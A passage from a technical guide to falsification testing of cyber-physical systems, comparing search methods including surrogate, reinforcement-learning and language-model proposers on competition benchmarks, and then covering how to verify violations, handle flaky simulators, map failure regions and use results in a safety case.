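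FReaK uses a more capable surrogate. It adds derived quantities to the system's variables so that a linear model can approximate non-linear behaviour. It then computes which states the linear model can reach, and uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness value. This works only if the software can translate the requirement into linear constraints, and the quality of the answer depends on how well the surrogate approximates the system. In the table by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK is the best 2025 tool on 20 of 21 requirements, and it found a violation of each of those 20 in every trial. The 2026 results leave out FReaK, the strongest surrogate method of 2025, because it did not enter that year.

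Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, train a second neural network instead of searching the surrogate. The surrogate network learns to predict an input's score, and the second network learns to produce inputs with low predicted scores. Their method, OGAN, fixes the whole input before a run, so it can test real hardware that cannot wait for the next decision. It assumes that the system is deterministic, and it can get stuck when the second network keeps producing inputs that come close to a violation without causing one.

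### Choosing inputs while the simulation runs

Reinforcement learning can use what happens during a run. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a software agent observes the system's output at regular intervals, receives a reward based on the requirement, and chooses the next input. If the finished run violates the requirement, the search returns the whole input sequence. Otherwise the agent keeps what it has learned and starts another run. The algorithm handles requirements that a condition must always hold, which the agent can evaluate at each moment from what has happened so far. If the outcome is only known at the end of the run, the agent gets much less guidance during it.

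CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, tries to give the agent better guidance. At each step, a monitor calculates how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, and this becomes the reward. One neural network proposes the next input and another estimates its long-term value. If the inputs can change every five seconds, a 50-second drive gives the networks ten decisions to learn from, while an ordinary optimiser gets one score for the whole drive.

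CRLFal violated all ten transmission requirements in all ten trials, although its developers allowed it only 100 simulations per trial instead of 1,500. Its advantage was largest on the requirements that random sampling needed hundreds of runs to violate. On easier ones it was sometimes slower than random sampling, probably because its networks had not yet learned anything useful. The method needs a simulator that accepts inputs step by step, and its networks have many settings, which an engineer may have to retune for a new system.

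Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* applies it to a prototype that warns pilots about other aircraft. The search looks for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It controls the random events in the simulation, such as sensor noise and pilots' responses, and explores sequences of them with Monte Carlo tree search.

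The reward is higher for sequences that end in a near collision and consist of more probable events. For example, three events with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001. One event with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.0025, so the second sequence would earn the higher reward if both led to a near collision. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking and allows the search to reward each step as it happens.

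The tester must be able to control the simulator's randomness and must know how probable each event is, but does not need access to the simulator's internal state. If the probabilities are wrong, the search will rank the failures wrongly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies the approach, with neural networks, to a prototype for small drones. Another version simulates two systems and searches for encounters in which only one of them fails, which helps when comparing a new release with an old one.

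### Language models as proposers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call their language-model method LLM-Falsifier. At each step, the model receives the requirement's formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs, each with its score, some output values and the moment that determined the score. The model replies with one new configuration to simulate.

LLM-Falsifier had 100 simulations per trial in a comparison with the 2025 competition entrants. It ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a violation with its first simulation in every trial. Its advantage over FReaK was often only a few simulations, such as 4.7 instead of 6.2 for the 50 mph requirement. The difference was larger for a requirement that all four gaps between five cars stay above 7.5, where LLM-Falsifier needed 9 simulations and FReaK about 110.

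For an engineer who needs dependable results, FReaK has a better record than LLM-Falsifier. LLM-Falsifier never violated the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, where the score takes only a few fixed values. Random sampling would probably have failed too with only 100 runs, but FReaK needed fewer than ten. The levitating magnet is required to settle near its target after the target moves. LLM-Falsifier violated this requirement in one of ten trials, after 97 simulations, while random sampling violated it in every trial, after about 39. LLM-Falsifier also never violated a version of this requirement that tolerates a larger error, or the steam condenser's pressure requirement. FReaK violated both in every trial.

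Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested the value of the extra information with a smaller language model. Given only numbered inputs and scores, the model found a way to break the 120 mph limit in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded in every trial, after an average of 1.4 simulations. Because the names and formula were added together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

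On the ten transmission requirements, successful trials rose from 67 of 100 with the least detailed prompt to 80 with the most detailed. On the other 11 requirements, they fell slightly, from 61 of 110 to 58. More detailed prompts made several of those searches faster but no more likely to succeed. For one five-car requirement with several nested time windows, adding the names and formula cut the successes from ten to five.

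The transmission may make the method look better than it is, because it has been a public benchmark since at least 2015 and a language model may have seen the requirements, and perhaps some counterexamples, during training. The drop in performance without names fits either explanation, since names could help the model reason about the car or recall a published answer. The failures on the gear requirements are some evidence against simple recall, because the competition reports include a hint for the first-gear requirement (throttle near 35%, then 0%, then 50%). A better test would use a private system model, or a copy of the transmission with its behaviour changed. The artificial competition models, whose outputs have names such as "b1", would also help, but LLM-Falsifier's comparison used the free input format, which excludes them.

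Descriptive signal names are less of a problem in practice, because an engineer knows what a product's signals mean and can explain them in the prompt, even if their names in the software are obscure. But the same engineer could also have suggested full throttle and no braking. Some of the first-run successes therefore show how much a blind optimiser loses by lacking obvious knowledge, rather than how well a language model searches.

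GLLMPro, the competition's own language-model entrant, used OpenAI's GPT-5 and also kept the original signal names. It asks GPT-5 for up to eight configurations at a time, discards invalid or repeated ones, and simulates the rest. It succeeded in 97 of 100 transmission trials, against 90 for random sampling, and broke both the 120 mph and the 4,750 rpm limits on its first run every time. But it took more than three times as many runs as random sampling on the fourth-gear requirement. On the five-car requirement with several time windows, it succeeded in seven of ten trials after about 251 runs, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 37.

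Each step of LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds on the transmission with the language model used for the main results. Smaller models took 4 to 11 seconds but usually needed more runs. All the experiments cost roughly $100 in fees. For the 35 mph requirement, LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 runs on average, compared with 74.4 for random sampling and 7.4 for FReaK. If the language model accounts for nearly all of the 82 seconds, LLM-Falsifier saves time over random sampling once a simulation takes longer than about four seconds. It saves time over FReaK only if a simulation takes over a minute, assuming FReaK's computation takes no time.

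### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start with a random baseline.** Mix uniformly random configurations with corners and check each run against every requirement. Spend a few hundred runs on this if they are cheap, or about a tenth of the budget if they are not. If this finds the violations the engineer needs, there is no reason to go on to a more elaborate search.
2. **Look at the scores before choosing an optimiser.** If most of them are identical, change the score or the input format first. A different search method will struggle on the same plateau.
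3. **Compare the cost of a run with the cost of choosing it.** For runs that take well under a second, use more random sampling, CMA-ES or line search. For runs that take minutes, Bayesian optimisation, FReaK or a language model can repay the extra computation. If a run takes hours, try a surrogate that imitates the system's signals, and begin with any configurations that an engineer or a language model can suggest.
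4. **Count the parameters that matter.** With two or three, a grid or optimistic optimisation may be enough. Standard Bayesian optimisation is reasonable up to about 15. Above that, use CMA-ES, line search or Bayesian optimisation within a local box. If the inputs change many times during a run and the simulator accepts them step by step, consider reinforcement learning.
5. **Allow for noise.** If the same configuration gives different scores, repeat promising runs or use a method that models the noise, such as Bayesian optimisation or HOO. If the engineer knows the probabilities of the random events and wants a likely failure, use adaptive stress testing.
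6. **Use prior knowledge, but keep part of the search free of it.** An engineer can supply starting points, a hand-written score, a map of likely failures for πBO or a description for a language model. Any of these can steer the search away from a failure that nobody expected, so reserve some runs for a search without them.
7. **Compare the chosen method with the baseline on equal terms.** Give both the same number of runs and repeat each several times, counting failed trials as well as the average number of runs in successful ones. If the method does no better than the baseline, spend the remaining budget on random runs, which also test every other requirement.

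## Checking the violations and mapping where they lie

A finished search leaves a list of configurations that appear to violate a requirement. Some of these apparent violations may be caused by a rounding error, a faulty monitor or a simulator quirk. Many of the rest may be the same failure found hundreds of times. The engineer should deal with both problems before asking anyone to change the design.

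### Replaying a violation

A replay should start from the saved file rather than the search program's memory, because colleagues will have only the file. The file should record the inputs at full precision. In the annual competition, rounding changed some of ARIsTEO's throttle angles to exactly 61.2 degrees, the angle at which the fuel controller's power mode begins, so the file described a test of the wrong mode. Khandait and colleagues concluded that the checker and the team were both right.

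The engineer then checks that every input is within its permitted range and recomputes the verdict from the recorded signals, using a monitor that shares no code with the search. For the charger, this would rule out any violations reported only because the temperature score was miscalculated.

Requirements with nested time windows need a finely sampled monitor. For the five cars in a line, FalCAuN set its control points five seconds apart, which is too coarse for the requirement that five-second stretches with a large enough gap between cars keep recurring. A monitor that considered only stretches starting at 5 or 10 seconds would miss a valid stretch from 7 to 12 seconds and could report a false violation. The competition's checker did not confirm the violations FalCAuN reported for this requirement.

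A system may still violate a requirement even if the checker does not confirm a reported violation. Part-X reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten trials, and the checker confirmed none of the 20. But ForeSee and GLLMPro found violations of both requirements in every trial, and the checker confirmed all of them. Khandait and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The simulator's time step can also create a violation. Suppose a charger run peaks at 51.3 °C with 10-second steps, 51.1 °C with 5-second steps and 51.0 °C with 2.5-second steps. The change halves each time, so the peak is converging to 50.9 °C, which is within the limit, and the violation came from the step size. If the peak had settled at 51.2 °C, the violation would be real.

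### When the same test gives different results

The charger model is deterministic, but some driving simulators give different results for the same test even with fixed random seeds. Small differences in rounding or the timing of parallel processes can grow until one run ends in a collision and another does not. Engineers call such tests flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test ten times in five combinations of a simulator and a driving system. The table shows how many tests passed in some runs and failed in others. The ranges cover four requirements, except in the last row, which covers only one.

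| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, using a driving system whose own randomness they could control. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations differed between runs. This is a looser standard than a changed pass/fail verdict, because running one red light instead of two counts as a difference. But some differences were large. At one four-way junction, the car passed safely in one run, got stuck facing another car in a second, and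 hit that car in two others. The team found no flaky tests in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator.

There is good reason to keep flaky tests, although *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found a physically impossible run in only one, where the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 tests, vehicles became unstable, for instance by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary driving that turned out differently each time. If a car hits a cyclist in one run out of ten, the engineer should report the collision and how often it occurred.

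Repeated runs can also change the number of failures found. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, Amini and colleagues counted 19 violations of the safe distance to other vehicles when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. For CARLA's built-in driver, the same comparison gave 0 and 645. Chance can hardly explain that difference. If 645 tests fail at least once in ten runs, at least 645 of the 10,000 runs fail, so running each test once should produce at least about 65 failures.

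Flakiness is a particular problem for guided search because the search picks out extreme scores, some of which are extreme only by luck. The engineer should therefore leave out the original run and estimate the failure rate from new ones. Ten replays without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26% (at 95% confidence).

### Checking in a second simulator

A violation may also depend on how one simulator models the vehicle or its sensors. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) investigated this by repeating search-based tests of driver-assistance software in two commercial-grade simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

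*Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritised failures that occurred in both. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin, a more specific model of the vehicle, better than either simulator alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) makes agreement between simulators part of the search, looking for tests that score badly in every simulator and have similar scores across them.

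It is sensible to start by investigating the violations that appear in both simulators, but disagreement between the simulators is a poor reason to discard the rest. If only one simulator models wet brakes properly, a failure caused by wet brakes will appear only in that one. Comparing the simulators also doesn't help with hazards that both leave out.

### Counting kinds of failure

DOO's 3,985 violating charger runs came almost entirely from one corner of the parameter space. To count failure regions instead of runs, an engineer can rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1, group violating runs that lie close together, and simulate points between the groups. If a point between two groups passes, the groups may be separate regions, although they could still connect through other violating points.

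Several measures describe how well a search has covered the space. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, divide the input space into equal cells and calculate

*coverage = log(number of cells with at least one run) / log(total number of cells)*

The logarithms keep the result readable when there are billions of cells, but they also make a narrow search look broader than it is. Dividing the charger's space into cells of 1 °C by 1 A gives 4,050 cells. If DOO's runs occupied 45 of them, they would cover 1.1% of the cells but score 0.46. A set of 4,000 uniformly random runs would cover about 63% of the cells and score 0.94. The measure also doesn't show whether the covered cells contain failures.

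For that, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, propose the coverage inverted distance (CID). They first run a fine grid over the whole space and keep the failing points as a reference set, Z. For each reference point z, they measure the distance d(z) to the nearest failure that the search found, and then take the average:

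*CID = (1/|Z|) · Σ d(z)*

Lower scores are better. In the paper's illustration with two failure regions, a few points in each region give 0.163, many points in one region and none in the other give 0.237, and many points in both give 0.084. Finding another thousand failures in the same spot barely changes the score. The engineer must already know roughly where the failures are to use this measure, so it is more useful for comparing search methods on small systems than for testing a new product.

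An estimate of the boundary also needs checking, and precision and recall measure its errors. Suppose an engineer predicts that 40 cells in the charger's map violate a requirement, when 28 do and 26 of those are among the 40. The precision is 26/40, or 65%, and the recall is 26/28, or 93%. Low precision means that many of the conditions predicted to violate the requirement are safe, while low recall means that many dangerous conditions are missed. To find one point on the boundary accurately, the engineer can simulate halfway between a passing run and a failing run, then repeat with the half that contains the change from passing to failing. Seven runs reduce a gap of 1 °C to less than 0.01 °C.

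Part-X estimates the size of the failure region. It divides the space, fits a surrogate model in each part, and gives 95% confidence bounds for the share of the space that violates the requirement. In the 2026 competition, with the fixed input format, both bounds were zero for the requirement that second gear stay engaged for 2.5 seconds, even though Part-X had found violations in all ten trials. Random sampling needed 74 runs on average to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 1.3%. A random sample is an easy way to check any such estimate.

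Studies of Pareto search often report other measures, including hypervolume, spread and generational distance, which *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes. These measure the quality of the set of best trade-offs between scores, and a search can do well on them while leaving most of the failure region unexplored.

### Does Pareto search cover the failures?

Sorokin and colleagues used their distance measure to test this on two systems. The first was an industrial valet-parking system, which they tested in a scenario where a car parks itself and a hidden pedestrian steps into its path. Three parameters set the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. A run failed if the car came too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast. The second was a neural network that reads handwritten digits, which they tested with slightly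 distorted images of the digit 5.

They compared uniform random sampling with three Pareto methods. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm, and OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidates towards good results found so far. The third method was a version of NSGA-II with added measures to promote diversity. On the parking system, each method had 2,000 runs and ten repetitions. The reference grid had 15,625 points. These are the average distances (lower is better) for three definitions of failure:

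| Failures in the grid | Random sampling | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 558 (3.6%) | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| 90 (0.6%) | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| 62 (0.4%) | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average every time, although its lead over both versions of NSGA-II was not statistically significant in the last row. It also gave the best coverage on the digit reader. In one parking comparison, NSGA-II found 429 failures bunched together, while random sampling found only 89, but these were spread through the failure region.

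Sorokin and colleagues explain this with a geometric argument. With two scores, the runs that no other run dominates form at most a curve on a plot of one score against the other, while the failures fill an area. A search that converges on the curve will leave most of the area unexplored, however long it runs. The argument assumes that the scores distinguish between runs. If many charger runs had the maximum score for both time and temperature, none of them would dominate another, and the best runs could fill an area too. The experiment doesn't depend on this assumption, and it counted every failure each method found, not only those in its final set.

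The result covers only cases where failures made up between 0.4% and 27% of the reference grids, so random sampling was bound to find some. If failures made up one millionth of the space, 2,000 random runs would almost certainly find none. Even on the parking system, NSGA-II found its first failure sooner than random sampling. Under the loosest definition of failure it took 1.5 iterations on average, compared with 5 for random sampling, and under the strictest it took 3.4, compared with 10. Guided search is therefore a good way to find a first failure, while random sampling is hard to beat for mapping a failure region that it can hit reasonably often.

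Pareto search also does well when the goal is to find the trade-offs themselves. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that harm a system's performance the most while changing its input the least. On one problem, it scored 0.704 for how efficiently it recovered the full set of best trade-offs, compared with 0.510 for random search.

### Spreading the search out

The diverse version of NSGA-II added a score that rewards distance from earlier finds, and replaced the most dominated candidates in each generation with random ones. On average, these changes closed 52.1% of the coverage gap between NSGA-II and random sampling, but the diverse version never covered significantly more than random sampling did.

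Restarting a local search helps more when the new starting points are well chosen. Adimoolam and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a dividing surface between two groups, to separate regions of high and low robustness. Their method samples randomly, favouring promising or poorly covered regions, then starts local searches from the least robust points in each region. It found a violation of a difficult requirement on an engine-control benchmark with every random seed they tried, while random sampling alone and CMA-ES alone both failed. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) combines the same kind of classifier with NSGA-II.

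A classifier can also help map the boundary. The engineer trains it on all the passing and failing runs, simulates configurations where its predictions are least certain, and retrains it with the results. This puts new runs near the estimated boundary rather than deep inside a known region. Some random runs are still necessary, because a classifier trained on one failure region can make confident but wrong predictions about another that its training data doesn't cover.

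If the engineer knows how often each configuration x occurs in use, written p(x), another option is to sample from the distribution of failures. This means drawing failing configurations in proportion to p(x) and never drawing passing ones. One way to do it is a random walk that starts at a known failure:

1. Propose a small random change to the current configuration and simulate it.
2. If the new run passes, stay at the current configuration.
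3. If it fails, move there with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)).
4. Record the current configuration, whether or not it changed, and repeat.

Over a long walk, common failures appear more often than rare ones. If p is the same everywhere, the walk spreads evenly over the region, which would correct DOO's concentration in the charger's hottest corner. But every proposed step requires a simulation, and a walk with small steps cannot cross a wide gap of passing conditions between failure regions. The engineer therefore needs a separate walk for each known region, and cannot use these walks to compare the regions' total probabilities.

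### From a group of failures to a repair

Triage starts with grouping failures that probably share a cause. Clues include where the failures lie in the parameter space, which requirements each run violated and what the controller was doing at the time. Two charger runs in hot conditions may need different repairs if one overheated during fast charging and the other missed the deadline because charging paused. A decision tree can describe a group with a readable rule. Sorokin and colleagues cite work by Ben Abdessalem and others in which failures on sharp bends suggested that the car needed another camera or one with a wider view.

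The next task is to simplify one example from each group. For a long sequence of events, the standard method is delta debugging, which removes part of the sequence, reruns the test, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. It tries smaller and smaller parts until removing any single event would make the failure disappear. The result may not be the shortest failing sequence, but it can be much easier to understand. In a lift-control test, a day of traffic with thousands of passengers might shrink to the few calls just before a bad decision.

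Flaky tests complicate this, because a shortened test may pass by luck. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, run each shortened test repeatedly and compare its failures statistically with those of the original. To save time, they try reductions provisionally and repeat the full comparison only when necessary. They tested the method on an industrial lift dispatcher that makes some choices at random and on a mobile robot in a flaky simulator. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added randomness without contributing to the failure.

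When the test is a fixed list of numbers, the engineer can reset one parameter at a time to its normal value and keep the change if the run still fails. The engineer can then move the remaining parameters towards normal in smaller steps. In the transmission drive that breaks the 120 mph limit, this would reset the four settings that take effect too late to matter, leaving full throttle and no braking from the start as a simple description of the failure. The order of resetting can affect the result, so the engineer may want to try more than one order.

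The simplified case is easier to judge for plausibility. An engineer who knows the product can say whether the conditions could occur together, how often, and what harm would follow. The answer determines what to change:

| What to change | When this makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The conditions are realistic and the harm matters | The charger requests less current on hot days |
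| The requirement | The limit is stricter than its purpose demands | Drivers can accept a longer charge in extreme heat |
| The stated operating limits | The product can avoid or refuse the conditions | The charger will not start above 37 °C |
| The test | The run could not happen in reality | A software bug lets a simulated car drive through a street barrier |

The barrier is a real example from Osikowicz and colleagues. Changing the requirement or the operating limits is tempting because it is easier than changing the system. A new limit needs a reason that would have convinced the engineer before the search found the failure, and an operating limit also needs something to enforce it.

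After any change, the engineer reruns the old counterexamples and then searches again, because fixing one failure can cause another. Suppose a charge on a hot day takes five hours and overheats the battery. Cutting the current by a third may keep the battery below 51 °C, but the charge will then take about seven and a half hours and miss the 7.2-hour deadline.

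## What the results can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Falsification can contribute violations, which show what needs to change, and searches that found none, which are much harder to interpret.

If a requirement sets a limit that must never be exceeded, one valid violation shows that the model fails it, and that the real charger does too if the model is accurate under those conditions. One failing run is not enough to refute a requirement that permits rare failures. For example, if no more than one charge in a million may overheat, the engineer also has to find out how often the failing conditions occur.

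An unsuccessful search shows only that one method found no violation with a particular score, input format and budget. In the 2026 competition, ATheNA ran 15,000 simulations across ten trials with fixed-format inputs without breaking the transmission's 120 mph limit, which GLLMPro broke on its first attempt every time.

*Part-X* attributes this weakness to the selective sampling that makes guided search fast, because it leaves the rest of the space thinly tested. In an abstract reproduced in CPSLab ASU's *Welcome to Part-X!*, some of the same researchers conclude that the lack of a guarantee limits the method's use as evidence in a safety case.

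An engineer can make an unsuccessful search more informative by planting known faults in copies of the model and repeating the search on each copy with the same budget. If the search finds violations in 18 of 20 faulty copies, it is at least sensitive to faults of that kind. If it finds violations in only three, its failure to find any in the original is weak evidence that the original meets its safety requirements.

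### Bounds from random tests

Independent random runs support a numerical claim. If a fraction p of configurations fails, the chance that N runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N*

After 4,000 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.075% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, 4,000 runs would produce no violations less than 5% of the time. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a violation, or nearly six years on a single computer at one minute per run.

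When some runs fail, the engineer can report a range instead. Grujic and colleagues repeated uniform random sampling five times and counted 147 violations in a total of 20,000 runs. That puts the failing share of the charger's parameter space between about 0.62% and 0.85%, with 95% confidence.

These figures hold only for the distribution the samples came from. Uniform random sampling also made 15,000 fixed-format runs without breaking the 120 mph limit, so the system probably fails in less than 0.02% of that parameter space. The format divides the first 20 seconds into four segments, and random values are rarely close to full throttle in all four. But a driver joining a motorway might well keep the pedal down, so the failure could be much more common on the road than in the sample.

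Uniform sampling tests the charger between 35 and 40 °C in one run in nine. That share is far too high for Norway and may be too low for Dubai. To make a claim about failures in use, the engineer has to sample from the conditions of use and justify the data used to describe them.

The bound also covers only the version tested. After a repair, the engineer needs fresh random configurations, because the team may have tuned the repair to the old ones. Repeating the test until a batch has no failures also weakens the claim. If the true failure rate is 0.075%, a batch of 4,000 runs has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A team that runs 14 batches without changing anything has about an even chance of getting at least one such batch, so the report has to include the batches with failures.

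### Correcting for a guided search

The share of violations in a guided search depends on the search as much as on the system. For the same charger, the share ranged from 11% to 53% with HOO, depending on the setting, and was as high as 99.6% with DOO.

Importance sampling corrects for deliberate oversampling. The engineer chooses a test distribution q(x) that favours dangerous conditions, and gives each failing run a weight that undoes the favour. If p(x) is the distribution of interest, the estimate is

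*failure rate = (1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x)*, summed over the failing runs

Suppose an engineer marks off the hottest, highest-current 2% of the charger's space as a corner. Half of 1,000 runs go to random points in the corner and half to random points elsewhere. The numbers of failures are made up:

| | Share of space | Share of runs | Weight per failure | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
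| Corner | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 175 | 7 |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |

The raw share of failures is 17.5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.7%, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. Uniform sampling would need about 38,000 runs to reach the same precision.

That precision applies only to the corner. By the formula for clean runs, 500 passes elsewhere are still consistent with a failure rate there of 0.6%, which would nearly double the total. A single failure elsewhere would add as much to the estimate as 49 failures in the corner. An engineer who expects unforeseen failures should therefore do more of the runs outside the region that already looks dangerous.

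The correction needs a known probability for every choice, and q must be above zero wherever a failure could occur. DOO has no such probabilities because it chooses its points by a fixed rule. HOO draws a point at random, but only from one cell, so the rest of the space has zero probability at that step. Grujic and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic optimisation biases an estimate of the failure probability, and leave the correction to future work. In the meantime, an engineer can use the search to locate the dangerous corner, discard the search's counts, and draw fresh random samples as in the table.

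Splitting is an alternative for very rare failures that breaks one small probability into several larger ones. The engineer runs 1,000 random configurations and sets a cutoff at the score that only the worst 10% exceed. Random walks from those 100 then generate 1,000 new configurations that all exceed the cutoff, with the same relative frequencies as in the original distribution. The engineer raises the cutoff to the score that only the worst 10% of these exceed, and repeats the process until the cutoff reaches the violation threshold. Six such steps give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from several thousand runs.

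Neighbouring steps of a walk are similar, so these runs give less information than the same number of independent ones. Splitting also depends on the score. If a failure is surrounded by conditions that score well, the early steps will probably discard that part of the space, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem.

### How Part-X estimates the failing share

Part-X tries to say something about the whole space, including the parts without a violation. It divides the space into boxes and handles each as follows:

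1. It simulates a spread of configurations in the box, then adds more where Bayesian optimisation expects low robustness.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores in that box.
3. If even the pessimistic predictions are above zero, it labels the box as satisfying the requirement. If even the optimistic ones are below zero, it labels the box as violating.
4. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the process.

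For example, a predicted margin of 5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 95% range from about 3 to 7, which is entirely above zero. A margin of 1 with the same deviation gives a range from about −1 to 3, which includes zero, so the box stays undecided. Part-X continues to assign some runs to labelled boxes and can withdraw a label if new results contradict it. It can also analyse another search tool's runs without adding its own.

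The main result is the falsification volume, the share of the parameter space that violates the requirement. Adding up the volumes of the violating and undecided boxes can greatly overstate it. On one mathematical test function, these boxes covered 29% of the space, but the estimate from the Gaussian processes was 7.6%, in line with random sampling.

*Part-X* also reports a test on the F-16's ground-collision avoidance, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. At each starting altitude, the researchers ran the algorithm 50 times with up to 5,000 simulations, and compared it with 250,000 uniformly random simulations:

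| Starting altitude | Part-X runs that found a crash | Lowest margin found by Part-X | Share of space, Part-X | Share of space, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | −38.5 ft | 0.0687% | 0.0679% |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | −0.04 ft | 0.00033% | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | +0.06 ft | 0.00031% | 0 |
| 2,400 ft | 0 of 50 | +61.7 ft | 0 | 0 |

The first row is good evidence that the method can measure a small failure region when there are only three parameters. At 2,338.4 ft, Part-X also found crashes that random sampling missed. Starting at 2,338.5 ft raises the lowest margin by the same 0.1 ft, and the aircraft probably always clears the ground, but the estimated failure volume hardly changes. A tiny positive estimate therefore doesn't show that a failure exists.

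The paper's conclusion suggests reading the volume as the probability that a falsifying input exists. This confuses the probability that such inputs exist with the share of the input space they fill. At 2,300 ft, they certainly exist but fill less than a thousandth of the space.

The theory behind Part-X makes five assumptions: the space is bounded and closed, the score is bounded, the score is smooth within each of a set of regions, the first samples produce a model that passes cross-validation, and the settings of the Gaussian process are known. In practice, the algorithm must estimate those settings from the same runs. The method also assumes a deterministic system, and the 2023 journal version leaves systems with random behaviour to future work.

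Even under these assumptions, the proven guarantee is weak for small budgets. For each labelled box with n runs, the proof allows an error term of at least

*δ = (ln(1/α) + 2 · ln n + 1) / n*

where α is the significance level. With 40 runs and α = 0.05, δ is 0.28. The guarantee multiplies (1 − δ) over all the boxes, so ten boxes of this size leave a guaranteed probability of only about 4% that the mislabelled volume is within its tolerance. The actual labels may be much better than that, but a safety case can't take their accuracy from the proof. The journal version of *Part-X* describes the method as one that provides "formal functional performance guarantees", which is too generous for budgets of this size.

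### Checking the competition's intervals

The 2026 competition report by Khandait and colleagues gives lower and upper bounds from Part-X "at 95% confidence" for the falsification volume of each requirement. Ernst (2022) had already published the same bounds in *ARCH-COMP 2022* for every model except the pacemaker, so most of the 2026 figures are four years old. Neither report includes an in-depth analysis.

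Neither report explains how the bounds were calculated from the ten trials, but the F-16 results suggest a method. Their published bounds match the average of the 50 estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, cut off at zero. Such an interval describes how much the algorithm's estimate varies between runs, but does not include any error that all the runs share. If the competition bounds use the same formula, an interval from zero to zero means that every trial estimated zero, not that the true share is zero with 95% confidence.

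Random sampling provides an independent check. Each trial stopped at its first violation or after 1,500 runs, so the total numbers of runs and violations can be calculated from the published averages. The table uses the fixed input format, in which all the tools search the same space. The third column shows a 95% range calculated from the random runs.

| Requirement | Random violations and runs | Share implied by random runs | Part-X interval |
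|---|---|---|---|
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 in 188 | 2.6–9.1% | 11.6–27.7% |
| Below 35 mph for 4 s if revs stay low | 10 in 1,566 | 0.3–1.1% | 5.8–19.4% |
| Fourth gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | 10 in 479 | 1.0–3.6% | 0–7.7% |
| Second gear stays engaged for 2.5 s (AT52) | 10 in 741 | 0.6–2.3% | 0–0 |
| All four gaps between five cars above 7.5 | 6 in about 8,400 | 0.03–0.16% | 0–0 |
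| Long enough gaps between the last two cars keep recurring (CC4) | 0 in 15,000 | Below 0.02% | 0–0 |

For CC4, zero is close to the true value but wrong, because ForeSee found violations in eight of ten trials and the checker confirmed all eight. The failing region is tiny, and ForeSee needed about 520 simulations on average to reach it. Someone who read the Part-X interval as evidence of safety would have missed a real failure.

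The zero for AT52 is harder to justify, because Part-X's own runs included violations. The score for this requirement takes only a few values, so a model fitted to many identical passing scores may predict the same score almost everywhere with little uncertainty. That would explain the zero.

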